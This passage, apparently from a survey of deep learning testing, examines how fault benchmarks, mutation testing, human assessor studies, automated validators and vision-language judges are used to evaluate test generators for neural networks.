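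The definition also affected the conclusions of the original study. In preliminary experiments, neither the diversity of a test set nor its coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified inputs. When the researchers counted clusters instead, one diversity measure correlated with the number of faults on four networks, with coefficients of 0.25 to 0.39, while coverage criteria mostly still showed no significant correlation. The researchers had good reasons for the switch, but evaluators should choose a definition before they see any results, because trying several makes a favorable result more likely.

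### Benchmarks of real mistakes

Tools that locate or repair developers' mistakes need a collection of mistakes with faulty and corrected versions of each program. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined 490 entries from five fault collections. They counted an entry as a fault if the network performed inadequately because of a human error during development or training. They excluded 185 entries, for example because a link was dead, the entry was only a how-to question, or the faulty and corrected programs were identical. Of the remaining 305, 84% came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

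The researchers then compared each fault with the post or code change it came from and checked four conditions.

| Condition | Example of a violation | Faults that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty program matches the source | The benchmark's authors enlarged the output layer from 9 to 3,557 neurons | 161 (52.8%) |
| The correction matches the source | The accepted answer fixed one likely typo, but the benchmark also changes two activation functions and the batch size | 222 (72.8%) |
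| The training data match the source | The authors cut a list of target values from a post into eight columns and used it as the dataset | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data are realistic | Every training example consists of either 128 ones or 128 zeros | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | | 47 (15.4%) |

The first two conditions ensure that the benchmark contains the mistake a developer made and its correction. The other two matter because the same mistake can be serious with one dataset and harmless with another.

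The 15.4% figure is harsher than it needs to be. Almost half of the 305 faults come from SFData, a collection of tensor shape faults, which are crashes caused by arrays with incompatible dimensions. Only 1 of SFData's 142 faults meets all four conditions, although realistic data hardly matter for such crashes. Without SFData, the share is 46 out of 163, or 28%.

Jahangirova and colleagues waived the two data conditions for SFData, which left 90 faults to reproduce. They ran each faulty and corrected program 20 times. To count as reproduced, a fault that caused a crash had to crash the faulty version while the corrected one finished. For a fault that lowered performance, the worst corrected run had to be at least as good as the best faulty run, and the improvement had to be statistically significant and not negligible in size. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), and 46 of these behaved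 the same way in every run. They could not reproduce the other 41, 19 of them because of outdated software. Most of the reproduced faults were shape faults. From the other four collections, they reproduced 20 of 46 faults, and 17 of these behaved the same way in every run.

A tool's score on these benchmarks may therefore be a poor measure of how well it finds mistakes developers make. In some entries, the benchmark's creators had reduced the training data or the number of training rounds, which gives the network a second reason to perform badly. A tool that reports insufficient training then gets credit for finding a problem the original developer never had. Researchers created four of the five collections to evaluate their own tools, so they may have unconsciously favored faults those tools handle well. The collections are also narrow, with MNIST used in 52 of the 90 faults that have well-known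 public datasets. Jahangirova and colleagues have published their labels, so evaluators can restrict a comparison to the faults that pass.

Even when a real fault has a known correction, other corrections may work equally well, so an evaluation that accepts only the known one can mark useful suggestions as wrong. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, searched for alternatives by changing the faulty programs step by step. They trained each candidate ten times and accepted those that performed at least as well as the known correction. When any accepted correction counted, the best tool's average recall (the share of the necessary changes that it identified) rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and the highest precision (the share of a tool's suggestions that were right) rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

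### How mutation testing works

Real mistakes are scarce, so many researchers plant their own. In conventional software, a tool might replace "<" with "≤" in one line and check whether any test notices. For a neural network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the original network and run the test suite on it.
2. Choose a mutation operator, which is a rule for planting a fault, and a setting for it, such as "delete 10% of the training data".
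3. Create the mutant. A pre-training operator changes the data or the training program, and the network then has to learn from scratch. A post-training operator directly alters the weights or layers of the trained network.
4. Run the suite on the mutant and decide whether the results differ enough from the original's to count as a kill.
5. Repeat this for other operators and settings, and calculate the share of mutants that the suite kills.

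Some changes are so slight that no suite could detect them, and including them would lower every suite's score. DeepCrime, a pre-training tool from 2021 with 24 operators based on real faults, therefore considers only settings that the training data can kill:

mutation score = (settings killed by both the test suite and the training data) / (settings killed by the training data)

*MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an operator that adds noise to part of the training data. If the training data kill every mutant with noise in at least 30% of the images, and the test suite kills only those with noise in at least 50%, the test suite's score is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

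### When does a suite kill a mutant?

Step 4 is hard because training involves chance. The network starts with random weights and receives the data in random order, so two networks trained by the same program give different answers to some inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of DL Mutation Operators* (2019) pointed out that accuracy may drop even when the original network is retrained without a planted fault. In Tambon and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the unaltered digit classifier had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so two trainings would typically differ by about eight images out of 10,000. If any drop in accuracy counted as a kill, the suite would kill a retrained copy of the unaltered network about half the time.

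DeepCrime uses statistical killing instead. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. The suite kills the mutant if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect size is at least 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. The effect size is

d = (mean accuracy of the originals − mean accuracy of the mutants) / standard deviation

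With a standard deviation of 0.06 points, an effect size of 0.5 is a difference of 0.03 points, or three images out of 10,000, so the second condition is lenient. With 20 networks on each side, it rarely matters, because a difference must have an effect size of about 0.64 to reach a p-value of 0.05 in a standard significance test.

Tambon and colleagues tested how consistent these verdicts are. They trained 200 original digit classifiers and 200 mutants for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied DeepCrime's rule. As a control, they compared originals with other originals. The table gives the results alongside the verdicts from the 20 networks that DeepCrime's developers had published. The last column comes from the replacement method that Tambon and colleagues propose.

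| Training data deleted | Samples in which the suite killed the mutant | Verdict from DeepCrime's networks | Ratio from the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – | 0.76 |
| 3.12% | 13% | Not killed | 0.91 |
| 9.29% | 45% | Killed | 1.00 |
| 12.38% | 47% | Not killed | 1.00 |
| 18.57% | 85% | Killed | 1.05 |
| 30.93% | 100% | Killed | More than 2 |

The false alarms in the first row are about what a 5% significance threshold allows. The middle rows are more troubling, because deleting about a tenth of the data makes the verdict close to a coin toss. DeepCrime's published networks even suggest that the suite can detect a loss of 9.29% but not one of 12.38%. Two researchers with the same program, data and test suite could easily report opposite results.

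The proposed method, probabilistic mutation testing, estimates how likely a kill is instead of giving a single verdict. If the suite kills the mutant in k out of 100 random samples, the estimate follows a Beta(1 + k, 101 − k) distribution. For k = 45, its mean is 46/102, or 0.45. The researchers repeat this with resampled pools of networks and average the distributions, which reflects the uncertainty from having only 200 trainings. They then measure how far the result is from two ideal cases:

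ratio = (distance from "never killed") / (distance from "always killed")

A ratio above 1 favors a kill, and a ratio near 1 is inconclusive. Deleting 9.29% and deleting 12.38% now lead to the same conclusion, that there isn't enough evidence. But the method takes ten times as many training runs in this setup, and its labels for weak and strong evidence come from a scale that the researchers derived from their own results. The probabilities would also change if the samples didn't contain 20 networks.

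*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) compared several definitions of killing a mutant for reinforcement learning agents and found that whether a mutant counted as killed depended on the definition. A mutation score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the definition and the number of training runs.

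### Killing probability

Statistical killing produces one verdict for a whole test suite. To find out which inputs expose a mutant, researchers calculate a killing probability for each input. They pair every trained mutant with a trained original and count the pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong:

killing probability = (pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong) / (all pairs)

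Here is an invented example for one image and ten retrainings.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Mutant | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Counts as a kill | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

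The killing probability is 4/10 = 0.4. Pairs 3 and 6 don't count because the original is also wrong. Someone who had trained only the first pair would have concluded that the image exposes the mutant, but with only the second pair they would have concluded the opposite.

The killing probability can be above zero even if the mutation had no effect. The original gets this image right in seven of ten training runs. If the "mutants" were ten more unaltered networks with the same success rate, the expected killing probability would still be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The formula doesn't subtract this baseline, so an evaluator should also compare originals with other originals, as Tambon and colleagues did for whole test suites.

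### Unstable mutants

Post-training operators add more randomness, because the tool usually chooses at random which weights or neurons to alter. *MUFF* tested DeepMutation++, a widely used tool of this kind, on four tasks: recognizing digits, recognizing speakers, estimating where an eye is looking and steering a simulated car. It applied the same operator once to each of 20 trained networks and measured the share of training inputs on which some of the resulting mutants were right and others wrong. This share averaged 57.15% across operators and tasks. For digits, it reached 96.67% when the operator inverted the outputs of neurons. Differences between the trained networks explain little of this, since the share was only 0.99% for operators that left the digit networks' predictions unchanged.

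The researchers also asked how many copies of a mutant someone needs to estimate its accuracy reliably. They considered a mutant stable if the relative standard error was below 5%:

relative standard error = standard deviation / (√(number of copies) × mean)

If a mutant's accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 11.2% of the average with 20 copies, and reducing it to 5% takes about 100 copies. For eye gaze and steering, most mutants were still unstable at 100 copies.

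MuFF, which the researchers built in response, adds copies until the mutant is stable and discards the mutant if 100 copies are not enough. Its two operators shrink some weights without changing their signs, which is gentler than inverting or shuffling them. MuFF then searches for the smallest change that the training data can still kill. On the steering task, its two operators needed averages of 21 and 29 copies, while six of DeepMutation++'s eight needed more than 80.

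Kim and colleagues judged the mutants mainly by their sensitivity, which is how much the mutation score falls when a weaker test suite replaces a strong one:

sensitivity = (score of the strong suite − score of the weak suite) / score of the strong suite

The weak suites left out inputs that were difficult for the network, such as images it classified with low confidence. If the strong suite scores 0.71 and the weak one 0.36, sensitivity is about 0.5. MuFF's average sensitivity was 60 percentage points higher than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points higher than DeepCrime's. MuFF took 339 seconds per mutant, compared with 23 for DeepMutation++ and 20,545 for DeepCrime.

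The copies can behave differently even when the average is stable. For eye gaze, MuFF's mutants still disagreed on more than 40% of inputs when they came from different originals. Sensitivity shows that mutants can separate a strong test suite from a weak one, which makes them useful for improving tests. But it doesn't show that they resemble the mistakes people make, and people don't shrink 5% of a network's weights by accident.

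### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Jahangirova and colleagues found that DeepCrime's operators could imitate only 62 of the 305 benchmark faults (20%). The share rises to 43% without the two collections for which DeepCrime has almost no suitable operators. In addition, 38% of the benchmark faults combine several mistakes, whereas existing tools plant one at a time.

A mutant could still be a good substitute if the same test inputs expose it. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested this with 86 faults from four collections. They planted faults in the corrected version of each program, using DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, and trained the original, faulty and mutated versions five times each. Then they compared killing probabilities. For each input, they took the smaller and the larger of the mutant's and the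 real fault's probabilities and added them up over the whole test set:

coupling strength = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the mutant's values)

similarity = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values)

An invented example with three inputs shows the difference.

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
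| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, so inputs that expose the mutant are fairly good at exposing the real fault. The similarity is only 0.8/2.0 = 0.40, because the mutant does not reproduce the failures on input 3. Pre-training mutants scored significantly higher than post-training mutants on both measures. This supports DeepCrime's approach, but the approach is slow. In an earlier study, creating and analyzing the mutants of one small digit classifier took more than 123 hours.

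Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, looked for ways to reduce this cost. They used the same 86 faults but only pre-training operators, and scored each mutant on two qualities. Realism is the similarity just described. Resistance measures how hard a mutant is to kill:

resistance = (1 − average killing probability) × (1 − overlap)

A mutant's overlap is high if the inputs that kill it also kill many other mutants. A mutant with an average killing probability of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.3 has a resistance of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is a typical value.

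Realism was low. The median for most operators was between about 0.15 and 0.30, although some mutants exceeded 0.6 and a few came close to 1. No operator produced realistic mutants at all settings and on all datasets. A mutant's realism was also largely independent of how hard it was to kill, so a tool that scores well on hard-to-kill mutants won't necessarily do well on real faults.

Ahmed and Makedonski then used three of the collections to select groups of operator settings in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both resistance and realism. On the fourth collection, this selection cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, which saves a lot of computing time. Median resistance and realism barely changed. Deleting mutants at random would also have left the medians about the same, so the share of mutants that were high on both qualities is more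 informative. It rose modestly, from 22.1% to 26.6%.

These realism scores are uncertain. Each killing probability is estimated from five trainings, so it can only take values in steps of 0.2. The researchers also compare the mutant and the real fault with the same original networks, so the two can overlap on inputs that the originals often get wrong by chance, even if neither the mutation nor the fault had any effect there. The most serious problem is the set of "real" faults used for comparison. Of the 86 faults, 67 come from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and Defects4ML, three of the collections that Jahangirova and colleagues examined. Of the faults they could check, only 2 of 36 from DeepFD, 11 of 38 from DeepLocalize and 29 of 68 from Defects4ML met all four conditions. A low score may therefore mean that the mutant is unrealistic or that the "real" fault is unrealistic.

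## Checking generated inputs with human assessors and automated validators

A failure reported by a test input generator counts only if people can recognize the image and the expected label still fits it. Most generators check neither, so the evaluator has to show the images to people or find an automated check that gives the same answers people would.

### Three properties to judge separately

Validity, correct labeling and realism are easy to confuse because ordinary photographs usually have all three, but generated images often have only some of them. In the following invented examples, a tool tests an animal classifier with images it generates from a photograph of a dog.

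| Generated image | Valid | Keeps the label | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dog in dimmer light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dog with purple fur | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lifelike cat | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lifelike car | No | No | Yes |

The cat can do the most damage in an evaluation, because checks of validity and realism would both miss the changed label.

Researchers disagree about whether a recognizable but unrealistic image, such as a purple dog, is a valid test input. Riccio and Tonella would count the purple dog as valid because people can still recognize an animal. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, consider cartoon-like images doubtful as test inputs even when the object is recognizable. The answer depends on where the network will be used. A network that sorts wildlife photographs will never receive an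 image of a purple dog, but one that filters uploads to a website might. If evaluators report realism as a separate number, readers can decide whether it matters for their use.

### Running a study with people

The evaluator starts by drawing the same number of images at random from the failures that each tool reports. A sample of everything the tools generate can overstate the share of failures that are valid. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that describes a photograph in words, changes a detail such as the color of a bird, and generates a new image from the changed description. Human assessors found that 99.7% of the images in a random sample had kept their labels, but among images that the network misclassified, only 82.7% were valid. Invalid images can be rare overall and still common among the failures, because networks tend to misclassify them. For example,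 if 30 of 10,000 images are invalid, and a network misclassifies those 30 and 143 valid ones, then 99.7% of all the images are valid but only 82.7% of the failures are.

The sample should also include unaltered images from the dataset. If people can't recognize 10% of real house numbers, a tool whose images are 90% valid has not reduced validity.

Assessors should be asked what the image shows without being told the expected label. For digits, Riccio and Tonella listed all ten classes plus an option for images that show no digit, so one question covered both validity and label preservation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list, so they offered the expected class, the network's answer, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Weissl and colleagues instead named a class and asked whether the image contained it, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". This works for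 any number of classes, and assessors can mark ambiguous images as "Unsure". But naming the class may lead people to see it, and a "Yes" doesn't show whether another label would fit better. Weissl and colleagues asked about realism separately, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Viewing time also affects how people label images. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) reused labels for CIFAR-10 images from people who had at most 200 milliseconds to view each image. People with unlimited time would probably recognize more of the images.

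Assessors should not know which tool made an image. Riccio and Tonella mixed images from all tools in every survey and used each image in only one survey. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, also randomized the order of the images. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), another such benchmark, assessors saw neither the generator's name nor the answers of the automated judge they were helping to check.

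Many researchers recruit assessors on crowdsourcing platforms, where some participants answer without looking at the images. To detect this, evaluators can include attention checks, which are images with an obvious answer, and discard the responses of anyone who gets one wrong. Riccio and Tonella also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. Evaluators should recruit more people than they need. In one of Weissl and colleagues' surveys, 71.6% of the responses were usable, and at that rate ten usable responses would take about 14 participants.

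Some tasks require experts. Ghobari and colleagues studied photographs of power lines to which a generative model had added rain, fog or snow. After about three hours of training, two labelers without a background in power lines could pick out distorted or implausible images. But they couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked under the snow, so experts at the company that used the images had to check this.

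The number of assessors per image varies widely. Riccio and Tonella used two, *GenOlympiad* three and *MDMR-Bench* five, while Weissl and colleagues had 9 to 11. With only two, a disagreement leaves no majority. But more assessors per image means fewer images for the same money, and the number of images determines how precisely the study measures each tool:

standard error of a share = √(share × (1 − share) / number of images)

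If 40% of a tool's images keep their label, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points with a random sample of 100 images and 11 points with a sample of 20. Asking more people about the same 20 images doesn't reduce this sampling error.

The evaluator should decide how to treat disputed images before seeing any of the assessors' answers. The analysis then counts how many images remain at each stage: reported failures, images on which the assessors agree, valid images and images that keep their label. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives the p-value for a difference between two tools. Comparing the network's prediction with the label the assessors chose is also useful. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network predicts "7", the network has still failed, even though the tool's expected label was wrong.

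### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella used this kind of study to test DeepXplore, Sinvad, DeepJanus and two other generators. DLFuzz alters pixels, as DeepXplore does, and Feature Perturbations alters the internal values of a network that generates images. The datasets were MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Each tool produced 100 failing images for each digit dataset. Every tool except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to draw ImageNet photographs, also produced 20 for ImageNet. All the digits started as 5s and all the ImageNet images as pizzas. The 220 assessors answered 110 surveys, two people per survey, and the researchers discarded images when the two disagreed about validity.

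The published SVHN results for Sinvad are 74% agreement, 90% valid and 9% with preserved labels, but each percentage has a different denominator. The assessors agreed on 74 of 100 images, 67 of those 74 (90%) were valid, and 6 of those 67 (9%) had preserved labels. The results for DeepXplore confirm that the last percentage refers to valid images. DeepXplore's 79% with preserved labels would be 79 of all 100 images or 54 of the 68 with agreement, and both counts exceed the 52 valid images. The correct count is therefore 79% of 52, or 41.

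| Tool (100 SVHN failures each) | Assessors agreed | Valid | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

DeepXplore ranks fourth by validity but first by the number of images that keep their label, while Sinvad drops from second to fourth. Sinvad often turned a 5 into a convincing different digit, so many of the network's apparent failures may be correct answers. Disputed images can't explain the reversal, because even if all 26 of Sinvad's were valid 5s, it would have 32 images that keep their label, compared with DeepXplore's 41.

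DeepXplore's lead over DLFuzz is less certain. Riccio and Tonella report that DeepXplore preserved labels significantly more often, which is true among the valid images (79% against 50%). But DLFuzz produced more valid images, and two samples of 100 often differ by six images by chance. A tester who wants usable failures has little reason to prefer either tool on this dataset.

The other datasets gave different rankings.

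| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept the label | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 | 69 | 18 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 98 | 20 | 19 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Sinvad | 96 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 89 | – | – |

DeepJanus did well on MNIST, where a vector drawing is a good model of a digit. On SVHN, it reduced colored photographs to black-and-white outlines. Some of DeepXplore's brightness changes left MNIST images almost entirely white or black. On ImageNet, Sinvad produced patchworks of unrelated details, and the assessors agreed on only half of its 20 images. Feature Perturbations uses a similar generative network but keeps the network's internal values within the range observed in training, which may explain why all 20 of its images remained recognizable pizzas.

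Comparing tools only by the validity of their generated inputs favors those that barely change the original inputs. DLFuzz did well because its changes are nearly invisible. Riccio and Tonella consider such tools more relevant to security, where an attacker might make these changes, than to testing how a network handles ordinary variation in inputs.

Every starting image showed a 5 or a pizza, so the counts may differ for other classes. A 1, for example, might be harder or easier to turn into another digit. On average, the share of valid images was 15 percentage points lower for SVHN than for MNIST. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the low resolution of the photographs, but the surveys included no unaltered images, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the tools.

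### Comparing generative models with 364 assessors

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations differ in both their generative networks and their search methods, so their results don't show which of the two matters. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, combined one search method with three types of generative model:

- A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.
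- A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to create images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.
- A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, in this case guided by a text description.

The search makes 25 altered versions of the code or noise behind a starting image and gives each resulting image a score:

score = (probability of the expected class) − (highest probability of any other class)

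An image fails if its score is negative. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give a score of 0.10, while 0.42 and 0.47 give −0.05. If no image fails, the search keeps the versions with the lowest scores, combines and alters them, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds.

Each model created 100 starting images for each of five tasks, and the search used those that the network under test classified correctly. The search ran once with small initial alterations and once with alterations ten times as large. Two assessors judged each failing image. The table gives the results for the larger alterations as failures → valid images → images that kept their label.

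| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model caused the most failures but produced the fewest usable ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was clearly the best choice. The paper's text reports that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts were 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven. The 32 is probably the difference between the two counts. Diffusion models are also slow. Generating one MNIST image took about a second, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for the autoencoder, so the same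 number of rounds takes a diffusion model far more computing time.

The validity percentages in this study are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues divide the number of valid images by all failures, including those on which the assessors disagreed. Calculated this way, Sinvad's validity on SVHN in the earlier study would be 67% instead of 90%.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger alterations reduce validity or label preservation across all the models. For the diffusion model on SVHN, however, larger alterations raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 while the number of usable failures fell from 15 to 4. Over all five tasks, this model's failures rose from 345 to 429 but its usable failures rose only from 154 to 162, so counting all failures, usable or not, would greatly overestimate the benefit of larger alterations.

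The labels of some starting images are also uncertain. The autoencoder started from real test images, whose labels are known. The GAN and the diffusion model generated their own starting images, and the only check was that the network under test predicted the requested class. Some of these images may never have looked like that class to a person, in which case the search didn't change the label. Including the starting images in the surveys would have shown whether this happened.

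### Automated validators

Human studies are too slow to run each time a tool generates images. The two automated validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, DAIV and SelfOracle, both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image doesn't belong to the dataset. One way to calculate it is

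reconstruction error = average over all pixels of (pixel value − reconstructed value)²

Suppose four pixels of a digit have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The error is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0) / 4 = 0.005. A tool then makes the black background gray, so the pixels become 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. An autoencoder that has seen only black backgrounds might produce the same reconstruction, and the error would rise to 0.065, although a person would still see the same digit.

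The validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of such images, 0.01% in Riccio and Tonella's study, would have errors above it. DAIV also needs a set of images that don't belong to the task, such as CIFAR-10 photographs for a digit classifier. Its autoencoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel instead of a single value. DAIV uses these to calculate how faithful the reconstruction is, and sets the threshold at the value that best separates the two sets of images.

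The validators' verdicts matched the human assessors' judgment 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and all three datasets. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have scored 88%, averaged in the same way, because people considered most of the images valid. The counts for the 914 images on which the assessors agreed show the problem more clearly.

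| Validator | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 40 of 95 | 216 of 819 |
| SelfOracle | 29 of 95 | 107 of 819 |

Most of the images that either validator rejected were therefore valid. SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections were all SVHN images from DeepJanus. It rejected nearly every image from this tool, including 46 that people recognized, but missed all 65 invalid images from the other combinations of tool and dataset.

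The validators were too strict on simple images and too lenient on complex ones. MNIST digits have a black background, so slight noise there makes an image unlike anything in the training data. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid MNIST images, and SelfOracle rejected 60 of DeepXplore's 75. ImageNet photographs contain so many textures and shapes that an autoencoder trained on them can reconstruct almost anything made of similar parts. Both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including Sinvad's meaningless patchworks. For DAIV, Riccio and Tonella used celebrity portraits as the images outside the task, but the portraits share so many features with ImageNet photographs that no threshold separated the two sets well.

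These validators are also biased toward certain tools. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations generate images with networks trained on the same dataset, so their images tend to resemble the training data whether or not they make sense to people. This is the shared-method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about. On SVHN, DAIV accepted all of Sinvad's images but only 51% of DeepXplore's, although DeepXplore produced far more usable failures. Neither validator checks labels, so both can accept an image of a 5 that has been changed into a perfect 1.

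Ghobari and colleagues combined automated checks with human review. Their validator, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original by 13 measures, including differences in pixels, texture and autoencoder error. The procedure is as follows:

1. People label part of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from the 13 measures.
3. The validator accepts predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold.
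4. People label a random selection of the remaining pairs, the classifier learns from the new labels, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until every pair has a label.

On the power line images, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with people labeling 19.5% of the pairs. On a CIFAR-10 dataset, the same accuracy required them to label 48.8%. Both accuracy figures include the human labels and count them as always correct, so all the errors fall on the remaining pairs, where the error rate was about 5% for power lines and 8% for CIFAR-10. This is still much better than accepting every pair, since only 54.2% of the power line pairs and 80.7% of the CIFAR-10 pairs were valid. But the power line test was easier than real use, because the researchers had removed the roughly 13% of images on which the labelers disagreed.

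Even without the repeated human review, the 13 measures together improved accuracy by an average of 15% over a threshold on autoencoder error alone. The thresholds and the classifier must be fitted to labeled images from the dataset being used, so a new dataset requires new human labels.

### Perceptual distances

Many evaluations use perceptual distances, which compare images by the features a trained network extracts from them. LPIPS compares an altered image with its original, and lower values mean the two are more similar. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) uses it to measure how natural generated images are. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so it can't identify which generated images are bad.

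LPIPS measures how much a tool has changed an image, which doesn't determine whether the result is valid. Closing the top of a 4 changes only a few pixels but can turn it into a 9, which makes the original label wrong. Replacing the background behind a dog changes most of the image, but the label "dog" still applies.

The evidence that these distances track realism is mixed. Weissl and colleagues compared FID with human ratings of images that their tool, HyNeA, generated at different learning rates, which control how strongly the tool adjusts the image generator at each step. The correlation was 0.82, and they then used FID in place of human ratings on two other datasets. But the learning rates ranged from ones that left images almost intact to ones that visibly damaged them, and all the images came from one tool and one dataset. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human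 Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found that FID, LPIPS and similar measures respond reliably to severe damage in satellite images but don't necessarily capture the finer features people use to judge realism. It warns against treating a better score as evidence of better perceived quality. FID may therefore be good enough to identify settings that ruin images, but not to rank two tools that both produce plausible ones.

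Among the three tools in Weissl and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, those with lower LPIPS distances got higher realism ratings from people. HyNeA had the lowest distance, about 0.32 for one of the classifiers, and the highest realism, 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. GIFTbench had a distance of 0.50 and a realism of 0.44, and Mimicry had 0.73 and 0.39. Three tools are too few to establish a relationship, since a random order would match the realism ranking one time in six. GIFTbench's ratings also come from only four images, because it supported two of the ten classes and each of the two surveys showed one image per class.

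### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text, so an evaluator can ask it the same questions as a human assessor. Unlike an autoencoder, it can also check the label. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses one to confirm failures of other vision-language models on tasks such as answering questions about photographs. Labels are especially likely to become wrong in this task, because rewording a question can change its correct answer even if the image stays the same.

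The judge first receives the original input with its correct answer, along with the altered input, and decides whether that answer still applies. The tested model's answer is withheld during this step so that it can't influence the decision. Only if the correct answer still applies does the judge assess whether the model was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of a sample of the confirmed ones. At these rates, the judge would confirm 817 of 1,000 suspected failures, of which about 725 to 773 would be real. People would also have to label a sample of the rejected cases to estimate how many of those 183 were real failures.

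Duan and colleagues also mention DeepNaqqal, a validator trained to match human judgments of generated images. It predicts whether an image is valid, but not whether its label still applies.

Benchmarks of image generators also compare automated judges with people, here on whether an image matches its instructions. In *GenOlympiad*, 41 people answered 365 questions of this kind, and the automated verdict matched the majority answer in 95.3% of cases. In *MDMR-Bench*, the best three judges agreed with people on about 85% of 5,924 decisions. These images come from generators built to follow instructions, whereas a test input generator searches for images that a network gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that one image can fool several networks, so a judge that is a neural network may make the same mistake as the network under test. Agreement on ordinary generated images could therefore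 overstate how reliable the judge is on images that cause failures.

How well an automated judge agrees with people depends heavily on which model is used and how. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models with expert labels for 2,400 outputs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.47 for the worst judge to 0.81 for the best. *GenOlympiad* tested a single judge in two ways on 117 questions. The judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time when it had to ground its answer in evidence from the image. A check against people therefore applies only to the model and procedure tested.

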